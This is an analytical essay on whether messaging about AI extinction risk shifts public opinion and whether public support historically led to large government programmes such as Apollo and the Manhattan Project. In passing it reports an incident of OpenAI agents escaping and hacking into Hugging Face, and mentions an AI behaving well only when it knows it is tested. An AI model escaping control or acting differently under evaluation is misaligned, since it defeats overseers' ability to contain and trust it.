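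Kestin and Soares calculate a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall rise. For the 35 answers that changed, this compares the hypothesis that people were much more likely to move up, in the proportion the survey found, with the hypothesis that they were equally likely to move up or down. The ratio makes random fluctuation a very poor explanation, but it can't show that the arguments moved people. After listening to Soares for an hour, some may have felt that a higher number was the expected answer. A control group that attended a different talk would have helped to separate these effects.

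People also chose from seven ranges instead of giving an exact number. The analysis counted a move from 59% to 61% as a rise of 20 points because it crossed into the next range, but counted a move from 41% to 59% as no change. The question about prior familiarity came only after the event, when people who had just heard many new arguments may have decided they had known less than they thought.

Soares was the speaker and a co-author of the study. The second survey took place the same evening, so it measured only what people thought right after the event. The event also had little room to change the audience's priorities. Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and this rose to 96%.

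### The case against the extinction message

A campaign has to reach people who would never go to such a lecture. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Philip Trippenbach and three co-authors argue that talk of extinction is the wrong way to reach them, for three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death, and such reminders make them defend their existing beliefs. They underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. And they engage more easily with dangers they can relate to their own lives, which is hard with an AI takeover because nobody has lived through one.

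Research supports each of these effects, but on subjects other than AI. Trippenbach and his co-authors acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the three barriers apply to AI. One of their examples also casts doubt on the first barrier, avoidance of death. They list *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, among the films that mobilised the public. They explain that the danger felt real to its viewers, who knew about Hiroshima and many of whom had lived through the Second World War. If that is right, people can face a message about mass death when they find it believable, and avoidance of death may not be the main obstacle.

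Their evidence that prominent warnings failed is mostly that web searches barely changed after the open letters of 2023. Their message test is more informative about framing. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time.

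Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. This is good evidence that most Americans would rather hear about jobs or children. The results don't show whether the extinction messages persuaded anyone, because the method, maximum difference scaling, only ranks the 18 messages against one another.

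Wording can also distort the score of a theme that has only three messages. The mental health theme did badly mainly because of one message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average would have been about zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as best about as often as they picked them as worst.

In the paper's focus groups, people cared deeply about losing their work but rarely connected that fear with political action, because many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. People can therefore find a warning about job loss more compelling than other warnings without taking political action.

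### Tests with a comparison group

The strongest evidence that an extinction message changes opinion comes from three experiments in 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided 10,800 people in the United States and Britain into groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about its present dangers, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient result afterwards.

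The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. That is the rise you would see if about one reader in four moved up one point and the rest didn't change. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31 points, which was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses.

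Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, and they found no consistent sign that it does. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms somewhat lower, but the larger third experiment didn't reproduce the drop. The result supports the view in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* that concerns about different AI dangers tend to add to each other. Participants still considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

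Full arguments had a smaller effect than one might expect from the headlines. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by the research group AI Impacts, members of the American public estimated the chance that very advanced AI would make humanity extinct or substantially powerless, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated it again. In the main round, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average rise was about 1.3%.

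One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to making music, although the survey presented it as a reason to think AI could threaten humanity. It did poorly at raising people's estimates of the risk, but they rated it the third most compelling. One participant gave a different argument four out of five for persuasiveness but lowered their estimate from 26% to zero. AI Impacts calls the survey "small and scrappy", and some of these answers are probably careless. They still give campaigners reason to be wary of relying on people's own reports of whether a message convinced them.

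Asking people whether a message changed their minds is also unreliable. In a pilot by Noah Wilson, participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Each figure is about four times the share who raised their estimates in the AI Impacts survey. Wilson's material may have been more persuasive, but people who have just read a warning also know which answer is expected.

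The choice of participants also matters. *Paper Summary* (Georgiadis, 2023) describes an early test of news items about extinction on Americans and Dutch people. The sample came from the online panel Prolific. A reader cautioned against drawing conclusions from the raw sample because its members are unusually liberal and educated, and 74% had preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump. Hoes and Gilardi also recruited from Prolific but balanced their samples by ideology and gender.

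The tone of a message affects which opinions it changes. In a test on 1,200 Americans, a fearful appeal raised people's sense of the risk more than a hopeful one, and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. The hopeful appeal produced the largest rise in support for regulation, apparently because it convinced people that regulation could work. A campaign for a safety programme would find the hopeful appeal especially useful, because few people will pay for a programme unless they believe that somebody can make AI safe.

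### Who gives the warning, and what they can point to

Advocates often cite experts to persuade people that the danger is real, but this was the least effective argument in the AI Impacts survey. The argument was that experts put a substantial chance, such as 5%, on human extinction. One commenter suggested that people who had started with a higher estimate lowered it towards 5%. If so, the argument might work better without the figure, or with people who think the chance is close to zero.

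The research firm Engagious found a similar problem with citing executives. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) summarises two rounds of focus groups in July and August, in which people turned a dial to show how they felt about a script as they listened. The first script used warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

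For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with the story of OpenAI's escaped agents hacking into the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. They began to mention *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator* as things that might actually happen. In 2009, one of Roko's critics had feared that such films made the danger look like a science fiction fan's mistake. A real incident seems to weaken that association, or even turn it into an advantage.

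Engagious describes the new story's effect as sizable, but it gives no sample size and didn't assign people to the scripts at random. In the second script it also admitted that the risk sounded like Hollywood, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI dehumanises them. Users had rejected the earlier claim because they didn't feel any dumber. The new story is the most likely reason for the improvement, but confirming that would take a randomised test that changes only the story.

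A respected messenger may still help. For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, the Institute for Family Studies showed American voters unattributed quotations for and against AI. Voters agreed most with Pope Leo XIV, followed by the Republican senator Josh Hawley, a critic of the AI companies. Because the quotations were unattributed, the result shows that the Pope's words appealed to people, but not how much his authority would have added. *Messages, frames and messengers* proposes an organisation that would study such questions and train trusted people to talk about AI, as the British body Climate Outreach does for climate change.

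### What is left a few months later?

As far as the published accounts show, all the effects so far were measured shortly after the message. The best indication of how quickly they might fade comes from research on persuasion in general. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. When researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, about 14% of the AI systems' original effect remained, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

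If the 6.4-point rise at Harvard faded at the same rate, it would shrink to about 0.9 points. This is only an illustration, because a live event on human extinction may be more memorable than a text conversation, and a campaign with enough money can repeat its message.

A demanding test of a message would be whether people later name AI as a risk without being prompted. Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory has asked people to name the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century, and it counts them as aware if they list AI, robots or computers. A campaign could show its video to a random half of a sample and ask everyone this question a month later.

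Counterarguments can erase a message's effect sooner than time does. In its first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments beneath each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same. When it removed the counterarguments, estimates rose on average. With 40 people the exact numbers mean little, but the reversal is striking. The Harvard audience also heard counterarguments and still became more worried, perhaps because Soares was there to answer them. One commenter suggested that AI Impacts follow each counterargument with a reply, which would show whether written replies work as well.

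Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) write in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* that people increasingly see AI both as a possible help to the environment and as a contributor to global energy demand. Campaigners who rely on anger about data centres should therefore expect the industry to reply with stories about AI helping the environment.

The optimistic script that Engagious tested did badly. Participants didn't believe its promises of miraculous progress in health, food production and the economy, or its description of AI as an infinitely patient tutor for children. A real opponent would probably choose better arguments, such as the point that American rules wouldn't bind China, which some conservative men in the same focus groups raised unprompted. That objection led most of them to favour a binding international agreement rather than a race.

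The evidence on behaviour is weaker still. Trippenbach and his co-authors asked people which messages would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative, but didn't count signatures or letters. Hoes and Gilardi included questions about a petition for responsible AI development, but their main article doesn't report the results. In the test of fearful and hopeful appeals, people said they were more willing to look for information and discuss the risks, but it's easy to say this without following through.

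One of the general persuasion experiments did measure an action. Professional canvassers and an AI system tried to persuade people to give real money to Save the Children. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. Campaigners may do better to ask for an action while people are still concerned. Some of the most popular videos about AI risk reach millions of viewers and invite them to subscribe to a newsletter, but don't ask them to contact anyone in government.

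### Extinction first, or jobs first?

The best argument for leading with extinction is that politicians have to know what their voters want prevented. PauseAI wants voters to press politicians on extinction itself, because policymakers now "face no political constituency that cares about existential risk". Voters who worry about chatbots and children aren't a substitute, because a legislator can satisfy them with a law about chatbots and children. In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, extinction headlines also didn't reliably make people care less about present harms, which removes one reason to avoid talking about extinction.

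Some people reject messages about AI risk for reasons other than disbelief. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examines the reasons given by the 26% of people who rejected the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, which 59% agreed with. Their most common theme was that other problems mattered more, and many brought up climate change. The statement's comparison with pandemics and nuclear war may have prompted this response by encouraging people to rank disasters. A campaigner could describe the danger from AI without mentioning other disasters.

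People who would rather campaign on nearer-term harms reply that years of warnings about catastrophe have produced little legislation. In *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an advocate points to a stalled AI bill in Britain and to the European Union's decision to delay and cut back parts of its AI Act. These are real setbacks, but the warnings may not have caused them. The companies that opposed the laws would presumably have lobbied just as hard against a campaign about jobs.

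Claims about near-term harms also have to be true to stay useful for long. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) includes an advertisement claiming that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. According to *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, that figure has no credible basis and is far higher than mainstream economic research supports. A survey can measure how well such a claim works on people who hear it once, but not how they will react in five years if most of them still have jobs.

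Engagious recommends a script that covers both present and future harms. It starts with jobs, children, data centres and privacy, then describes the Hugging Face incident, then explains how AI might cause a catastrophe or threaten humans by itself, and ends with specific government measures. Starting with present harms earns the listener's trust, and the incident makes the future harms plausible. This is probably the most promising approach, at least when people will listen to the whole script, as focus-group participants have agreed to do. Someone scrolling on a phone may leave after the part about jobs, so the first part of the message still matters most.

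### Would support won on jobs carry over?

A campaign for ordinary safety rules may not need to change what people think about AI risk. Participants in the first Engagious round supported all six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The measures included government tests of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a switch to turn off an AI in a crisis. Someone who wants such a switch because they distrust technology companies is as useful to a campaign for it as someone who fears extinction.

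Some evidence also suggests that a general preference for safety carries over from one use of AI to another. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical regulations with randomly varied features. Proposals that put safety ahead of innovation were 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen, and the preference was about equally strong for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

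Other preferences were less consistent across settings. People preferred government control to self-regulation by companies in policing and warfare, but had no clear preference between the two in the workplace. They also favoured international rules more strongly for warfare than for the workplace. A safety programme, particularly one shared between countries, needs people to trust governments and accept international control, and concern about the workplace seems to help least with these.

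Blue Rose Research ran experiments with more than 1,000 videos and found that populist messages about AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. Its example advertisement promises anyone who loses their job to AI a new one, with their income, healthcare and home protected, all paid for by corporations and billionaires. It doesn't mention superintelligence or safety research. A campaign that copied this approach could make AI a partisan issue, and it could win everything it asked for while the race to build superintelligence continued.

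What matters is whether a policy that would satisfy the supporters also deals with superintelligence.

| Main worry | A policy that might satisfy it | Effect on the danger from superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Guaranteed work and income | None by itself |
| Children | Age limits on chatbots | Very little |
| Data centres | A local veto | Some delay, if companies can't build elsewhere |
| Extinction | A halt until there is proof of safety | Large, if governments enforce it |

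*From Catastrophic to Concrete* proposes that institutions created in response to near-term harms could later help address more distant ones. Public anger over suicides that followed chatbot conversations could lead to compulsory testing, independent audits, liability and protection for whistleblowers, which governments could then extend to more dangerous systems. As a precedent, the paper cites environmental policy, in which separate concerns such as air quality, biodiversity and energy security merged into one lasting agenda. It concedes that the effect isn't automatic and that a campaign could get no further than parental controls.

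Audits built for chatbots would at least give governments inspectors and legal access to the companies, but the inspectors would still need new methods. Checking whether a chatbot encourages self-harm is very different from finding out whether a highly capable AI behaves well only because it knows that someone is testing it. Developing those methods would be part of a safety programme, and the public would have to support that spending separately.

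Hoes and Gilardi's article concentrates on whether extinction headlines affect concern about present harms, so it provides little evidence on whether messages about present harms increase concern about extinction. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to see a message about jobs, data centres or extinction, then asking whether they would pay for safety research. They would also need to ask what people thought the message meant. One canvasser was surprised that they could talk to voters about losing control over AI. Someone else replied that ordinary people take the phrase to mean their own lack of power over how companies, employers and governments use the technology. Voters who understand it that way may agree with a warning about superintelligence while thinking about how their employer uses AI.

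## Has public support led governments to start large programmes before, and how long did it take?

Governments have started very large technical programmes without waiting for public support. The United States built the atomic bomb in secret, and it paid for the Moon landings while most Americans thought they weren't worth the cost. Opinion mattered more in two other cases. Atomic scientists campaigned successfully for civilian control of atomic energy in the United States within a year of Hiroshima, but they failed to bring the bomb under international control. In climate policy, the model Roko had in mind in 2009, more than four decades passed between the first world climate conference and a very large American programme.

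### The Manhattan Project

A handful of physicists persuaded President Franklin Roosevelt to support nuclear research. Albert Einstein wrote to him on 2 August 1939 to warn that such research might lead to powerful bombs and that German physicists were working on uranium, as the Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events* records. Roosevelt set up a committee that October. The first government money followed in February 1940, and Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* gives the amount as $6,000.

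On 9 October 1941 Roosevelt met Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research. Roosevelt told him to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, and said he could find a way to pay for it. In January 1942 Roosevelt approved the next report with a handwritten note telling Bush to keep the report in his own safe, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. He approved the full-scale plants on 28 December 1942, less than three and a half years after Einstein's letter.

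Bush wanted to keep the request away from Congress. He told Roosevelt that defending it before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" of the project, and he doubted that any committee would see the bomb as more than science fiction (Wellerstein 2011, *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget*). Bush estimated the cost at $400 million, but the project ended up costing about $2 billion. When Congress voted $800 million for it in 1944, only eight legislators knew what the money was for, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*.

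By early 1945 the Manhattan Project was becoming hard to keep secret. Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, described the problem that February in a *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945). His department had spent $1.2 billion on the project, taken from budgets for army engineering and war production. But the project employed 120,000 people, and members of Congress were hearing rumours of waste from their constituents. One congressman, Albert Engel, threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson suggested showing Engel a rough breakdown of the spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy him for the time being.

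Roosevelt started the American atomic bomb programme because he feared that Germany would build a bomb. Public support played no part in the decision, and Congress played very little. A government would find it harder to hide an AI programme of that size today, because several companies already advertise what they are trying to build and people object to their data centres. But officials who fear a rival don't need pressure from voters to start one.

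### Apollo

Apollo is the better test because the government announced it and spent the money openly while pollsters were asking the public about it.

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, the US Army, the Air Force and then the new space agency, NASA, drew up plans for a Moon landing. President Dwight Eisenhower rejected NASA's plan in December 1960, after his advisers had put the cost at $34–46 billion. John F. Kennedy postponed the decision in March 1961. On 12 April, the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, and five days later an American-backed invasion of Cuba began at the Bay of Pigs, where it failed. Kennedy asked his vice president, Lyndon Johnson, to find a space programme "in which we could win". On 25 May, 43 days after Gagarin's flight, Kennedy announced the goal of a Moon landing to Congress. Logsdon reconstructs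 these weeks in *The Apollo Decision and Its Lessons for Policy-Makers* (1970), using memoranda and interviews with Kennedy's advisers.

Most Americans didn't want to pay for the Moon programme. After Kennedy announced the plan, Gallup found 33% in favour and 58% against, according to Pessimists Archive's *Most Americans Opposed the Moon Landing* (2025). In 1964 only 26% told Gallup that the country should go all out to beat the Russians to the Moon, and in 1965 Gallup found that 39% wanted to get there first regardless of cost. That year 57% told Harris, another pollster, that the money would be better spent on taking the salt out of seawater, as HuffPost reports.

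*Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (Launius, 2003) found only one poll, taken at the time of the landing in July 1969, in which a majority (53%) thought Apollo was worth the expense. A year later, 56% said it hadn't been worth the cost, according to Good Morning America. Launius warns that answers about funding depend heavily on a question's wording, but wording is unlikely to explain the whole pattern because so many different questions produced similar results.

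Opinion still mattered, in a broader sense than poll results. Kennedy's aide Ted Sorensen told Logsdon that the reaction to Gagarin's flight had convinced the president that the country and Congress would back an all-out effort. Kennedy seems to have been responding to newspapers, congressmen and foreign governments, which is closer to elite opinion than to public opinion. He only needed the general public to go along with the effort, which it did.

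Public acquiescence lasted long enough for NASA to complete Apollo. *Where No Man Has Gone Before* describes the first serious resistance NASA met, in 1963, when it asked Congress for $5.7 billion, a 54% rise in one year. Spending peaked in 1966, when NASA received about 4.4% of the federal budget, according to CBS News' *Apollo 11*. NASA's official figure for the cost of the whole programme was $25.4 billion (Dreier, 2020, *A Higher-Fidelity Cost Analysis of Project Apollo*).

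A smaller group kept the programme funded. Johnson and NASA's administrator, James Webb, designed it to keep the aerospace industry's support and build a larger constituency. Launius concludes in a later study (abstract reproduced in Cowing 2018, *NASA's Quest for Human Spaceflight Popular Appeal*) that public support mattered less to NASA than most people have claimed, and that a small base of supporters advanced its work. An AI safety programme could build such a base by giving contracts to universities and companies. But some of the obvious contractors are racing to build superintelligence, so winning their support might compromise the programme's aim.

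### The atomic scientists' campaign

After Hiroshima, some of the people who had built the bomb pushed for civilian control of it in the United States and for international control, but they achieved only the first.

In October 1945 President Harry Truman called for quick passage of the May-Johnson bill, which the Army had helped to draft. It would have given a new atomic commission sweeping powers and punished breaches of secrecy with up to ten years in prison. Many Manhattan Project scientists thought the bill threatened their whole discipline. According to the American Physical Society, they ran a publicity campaign and lobbied in Washington over the autumn and winter, arguing for civilian control, less secrecy and international control of atomic weapons.

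Congress dropped the May-Johnson bill in favour of one from Senator Brien McMahon. The Senate passed McMahon's bill on 1 June 1946 and the House on 20 July, according to Atomic Archive, and Truman signed it on 1 August. Replacing one bill with the other had taken ten months. The scientists' movement in particular had argued that May-Johnson gave the military too much power, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The scientists lost on secrecy, since the final act put strict controls on atomic information.

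This is the fastest success among the four cases, and it owed little to a change in mass opinion. Eberhart (1947) reported on surveys from June and August 1946, just as Congress was finishing the act. About 98% of Americans had heard of the atomic bomb, yet half said they weren't at all worried about it, and only a quarter said they were worried. Few of the unworried thought the bomb was harmless. Most said there was no use worrying about something they couldn't help, that they were too busy, or that it was somebody else's job ("I let the government worry about it," one person said).

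International control had much less public support. A third of Americans couldn't say what the United Nations was for, even in general terms. Those who could were overwhelmingly against giving it control of the bomb, and most of them took the proposal to mean handing the secret to foreign countries. Many had told the interviewer a moment earlier that other countries would soon have the bomb anyway, but they didn't connect the two answers. Later, 55% told Gallup that developing the bomb had been a good idea, down from 69% in September 1945, while the share who wanted to keep making it had risen to 70%, as Time reported.

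The United States presented its plan for international control to the United Nations in June 1946. The plan failed because the Soviet Union wanted America to give up its bombs first and distrusted the proposed inspections, so public opinion probably didn't decide the outcome. Strong public support for the plan couldn't have changed Soviet policy. It might have allowed Truman to offer better terms, though nobody can say whether Stalin would have accepted them.

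The public response to the atomic bomb weakens the case for an opinion-first strategy on AI. After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, nearly everyone knew about the new technology and respected scientists were explaining the danger, but most people still left the problem to the government. The scientists won where they had a specific bill to oppose, another to support, and a Congress that could settle the question by itself.

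### Climate policy

Scientists began to recognise climate change as a potentially serious problem in the 1950s, and the first World Climate Conference took place in 1979. In June 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that global warming had begun. By 1989 more than 60% of Americans told Gallup they worried about it at least a fair amount. The climate campaign had by then roughly completed the first two steps of the opinion-first strategy.

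Large-scale federal action took another 33 years. In 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that spared developing countries from new limits, which ruled out the Kyoto Protocol before diplomats had finished it. In 2009 the House passed a bill to cap emissions and let companies trade permits, but the Senate never voted on it. In August 2022 Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, whose climate measures could cost from hundreds of billions to more than a trillion dollars.

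Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* credits the size of the act to decades of work to raise the issue's prominence, and the quality of its details to organisations that had spent years working out policies and getting to know politicians and their staff. Both claims are plausible, but the essay doesn't test them against other explanations. It mentions a strong one, the fall in the price of solar panels, which cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as they do now. Even if the public had been equally worried in 1975, it couldn't have bought the same programme at an acceptable price.

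Party control also mattered. The act passed the Senate by one vote, with no Republican votes, and in 2025 a Republican Congress cut back many of its tax credits. Climate advocates had won over a majority of the public but not both parties, so the next election could put their programme at risk. Americans are so far less divided by party over AI, which may be the most useful difference between the two issues.

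Many economists in the climate movement wanted to make pollution more expensive, but Congress repeatedly refused and eventually subsidised clean energy instead. Voters accepted spending more easily than limits on how they lived. Current polls on AI show the opposite pattern, with strong support for restraint and little sign of enthusiasm for research spending. However, few Americans have yet had to give up anything to slow AI down.

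| Case | First advocacy | Public opinion | Decision | Time taken | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | August 1939 | The public didn't know | December 1942 | 3.4 years | About $2 billion |
| Apollo | October 1957 | Most thought it wasn't worth the cost, except in July 1969 | May 1961 | 3.6 years | $25.4 billion |
| Civilian control of atomic energy | Autumn 1945 | Nearly all knew of the bomb, half weren't worried | August 1946 | Under a year | Not a spending decision |
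| International control of atomic energy | 1944–45 | Most opposed it | None | Never happened | None |
| US climate programme | 1979, if not earlier | Most worried by 1989 | August 2022 | 43 years | Hundreds of billions or more |

Broad public concern clearly came before the decision only in the climate case, which was also by far the slowest. This doesn't mean that public concern slows governments down, because climate advocates had to fight oil companies and carmakers, whereas Bush and Kennedy each had a rival to beat and no powerful industry in their way. A programme to outdo China in AI would resemble the first two cases, and one to restrain AI companies would resemble the climate case.

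### How often does policy follow opinion?

Four famous cases are too few to show how often policy follows opinion, but political scientists have compared polls with policy across hundreds of issues. In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro looked at 357 large shifts in American opinion between 1935 and 1979 and checked what had happened to policy about a year later. In a third of the cases, policy hadn't changed. When it had, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time.

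Policy can move in the same direction as public opinion without giving the public what it wants. Opinion may not have caused the change either, since a president or a war can move both at once. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips used a stricter test in *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), comparing 39 policies in the 50 American states with what a majority in each state wanted. Policy matched majority opinion only about half the time. It matched more often on salient issues, perhaps because legislators expect voters to notice what they do on those issues. Few voters will punish a politician over a policy they have never thought about, and superintelligence has been in that position for most of its history as a political issue.

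*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Page, is the most disputed study. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed policy change, and checked whether the government had adopted the change within four years. They estimated that the views of people near the top of the income scale and of organised interest groups each had a substantial effect on the outcome. The average citizen's views had almost no effect once the analysis accounted for those of the other two groups.

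*When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), a reply by Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, points out that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of the proposals in Gilens and Page's data. When they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Omar Bashir's *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015) argues that the statistical method makes it hard to separate the influence of two groups with such similar views, and that the model explains only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. Gilens and Page answer that if average citizens win only when the rich happen to agree with them, they win by luck rather than through their own power.

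If Gilens and Page are right, an AI safety campaign would gain more by winning over donors, executives and professional associations than by winning over another million voters. Ordinary voters are worth persuading if their critics are right, though a campaign would seldom have to choose between ordinary voters and the rich.

Gilens and Page found that when about 80% of the public favoured a change, the government adopted it only 43% of the time. This finding doesn't depend on the dispute over whose views counted. Opponents can block a bill at many points in the American system, so existing policy tends to stay in place. Current policy lets companies keep developing more powerful AI, so people who want to stop superintelligence have to get a new law passed, whereas opponents of a dam or a pipeline can use delay to their advantage.

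Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, is more optimistic about large majorities. He compared more than 500 surveys with American decisions on four nuclear arms control initiatives. He found that support below 50% rarely influenced officials. Support of 60–69% succeeded even against powerful opposition within the government, and support of 80% or more overcame all political opposition.

Graham's scale can't safely be applied to current polls on AI. By that scale, the 64% who told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that superhuman AI should wait for proof of safety, or never be built, would be enough to influence policy, and the roughly 8 in 10 Americans who want the government to keep AI under human control would be irresistible. But Graham derived his thresholds from a few prominent treaties and proposals that had a president's attention, while Gilens and Page included many proposals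 that hardly anyone was following. The AI questions also describe an aim rather than a bill. Support for an aim can easily reach 80%, and it usually drops once a bill specifies who will pay.

Graham also says that government leaders mostly mistake the views of a politically active minority, less than a tenth of the public, for the views of everyone. If he is right, part of an opinion-first strategy is showing officials what people already think.

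### Policy windows

Apollo's advocates spent more than three years on studies and failed requests before succeeding in six weeks. The political scientist John Kingdon offered a general explanation of this pattern in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after several years of interviewing people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington.

Kingdon describes three processes that run largely separately. Officials come to see some conditions as problems that need attention. Specialists develop and refine proposals, often for years, whether or not anybody in power wants them. The political situation changes with elections, pressure from organised groups and what officials take to be the national mood. Major change becomes possible when there is a pressing problem, a proposal that seems to solve it and politicians with a reason to act, all at the same time. Kingdon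 calls such a moment a policy window. It may open because of a crisis or on a predictable date, such as the start of a new presidency, and it usually closes quickly as attention shifts or officials feel they have done enough.

Policy windows are short, so nobody has time to invent a good policy after one opens. Officials choose from the ideas already available and prefer familiar ones. Kingdon calls the work of making an idea familiar "softening up". This work can look like failure for years because the speeches, reports and failed bills produce no law, but on his account they make a later law possible.

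This is the best theoretical case for working on opinion when nothing can pass, because a campaign's effect may stay invisible until a crisis. In a hypothetical example, a campaign might raise support for an AI safety programme from 20% to 40% and see no effect in a normal year. If a serious accident then added another 20 points for a few months, support would reach 60%, rather than the 40% it would have reached without the campaign. By Graham's scale, officials can ignore a proposal with 40% support but probably can't ignore one with 60%.

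Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) offers some evidence that preparation matters. He found that after earthquakes Congress discussed how to limit future damage, whereas after hurricanes it talked mostly about relief. Seismologists and engineers had formed a group with earthquake proposals ready, and there was no comparable group for hurricanes. The atomic scientists' experience is consistent with this. The American government didn't publish a detailed plan for international control of atomic energy until March 1946, seven months after Hiroshima, when relations with the Soviet Union were already getting worse.

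In both examples, however, a prepared proposal and a group of experts to promote it were what mattered. In Kingdon's account, mass opinion matters mainly through the national mood, which officials judge from mail, meetings and the press as well as from polls. Popular magazines and television films had promoted space travel, including trips to the Moon, to the American public in the 1950s, yet most people still opposed Kennedy's plan after he announced it. The theory therefore supports preparing proposals and elite opinion more strongly than persuading millions of people. Analysts tend to identify a window only after a proposal has gone through it, so advocates can't use the theory to predict whether or when one will open for AI.

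Logsdon reached similar conclusions about Apollo 14 years before Kingdon's book. He thought that another decision like it would need four things.

| Logsdon's condition | Apollo in 1961 | A safe superintelligence programme |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders can be confident that the goal is technically feasible | Yes, it needed no breakthrough | No, researchers disagree about whether anyone can do it |
| Enough debate to show who supports and opposes it | Three years of it | Plenty on restraint, little on building |
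| A dramatic occasion for decision | Gagarin's flight and the Bay of Pigs | Possibly the incidents of 2026, or something worse |
| Leaders who favour large government projects and have the skill to start them | Kennedy and Johnson | Depends on who holds office |

Feasibility is the biggest obstacle. Kennedy asked his experts whether America could land on the Moon first and got a fairly reliable answer, because the job extended technology engineers already understood. A president who asked today whether a laboratory could build a controllable superintelligence by 2035 would get answers ranging from "probably" to "certainly not". Public support can't resolve that uncertainty, but it could help fund research that might, and a president could start such research without promising success. The Manhattan Project is a more encouraging precedent than the Moon landing, since Roosevelt began with a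 small sum to find out whether a bomb was possible and committed the rest in stages.

A shock that makes a government willing to start a large programme can also lead it to choose the wrong one. Kennedy asked which space project the United States could win, not which would do the most good, and his advisers had a proposal for a Moon landing ready. If a Chinese company causes a similar shock in AI, the proposal that best fits the public mood will probably be a race against China.

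### Is there enough time?

A lag of several years between public support and a government programme would make the plan fail if superintelligence is two years away, but would do no harm if it is 50 years away. Second Thoughts makes the same point about its comparison with climate change, noting that AI will probably develop faster than the climate changes and that safety work will have to keep up unless regulation slows AI down.

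Forecasters disagree widely, partly because they are predicting different things. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027* and Plan A, is among those who expect fast progress. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo and two colleagues estimate that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures this length as the time a skilled person would need for tasks, mostly in software, that the AI has a 50% chance of completing. It estimated a length of 16 hours or more for the best system it tested in March 2026.

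If that pace continued, AI would reach tasks that take a person a full working year, about 2,000 hours, after seven doublings:

log₂(2,000 / 16) ≈ 7, and 7 × 4 to 4.5 months ≈ 28 to 31 months

That would be in the second half of 2028, but this date is only an extrapolation, and METR regards its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. A system that completes year-long software tasks half the time could probably speed up the research that leads to superintelligence, but it would not be a superintelligence itself.

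Forecasts on the site Metaculus fall in the middle. In July 2026, its users expected a "weakly general" AI in August 2028. This means a single system that can pass a conversation test, do well in certain exams and learn an old video game. They expected a "general" AI, which must also pass a harder conversation test and assemble a model car, in October 2032.

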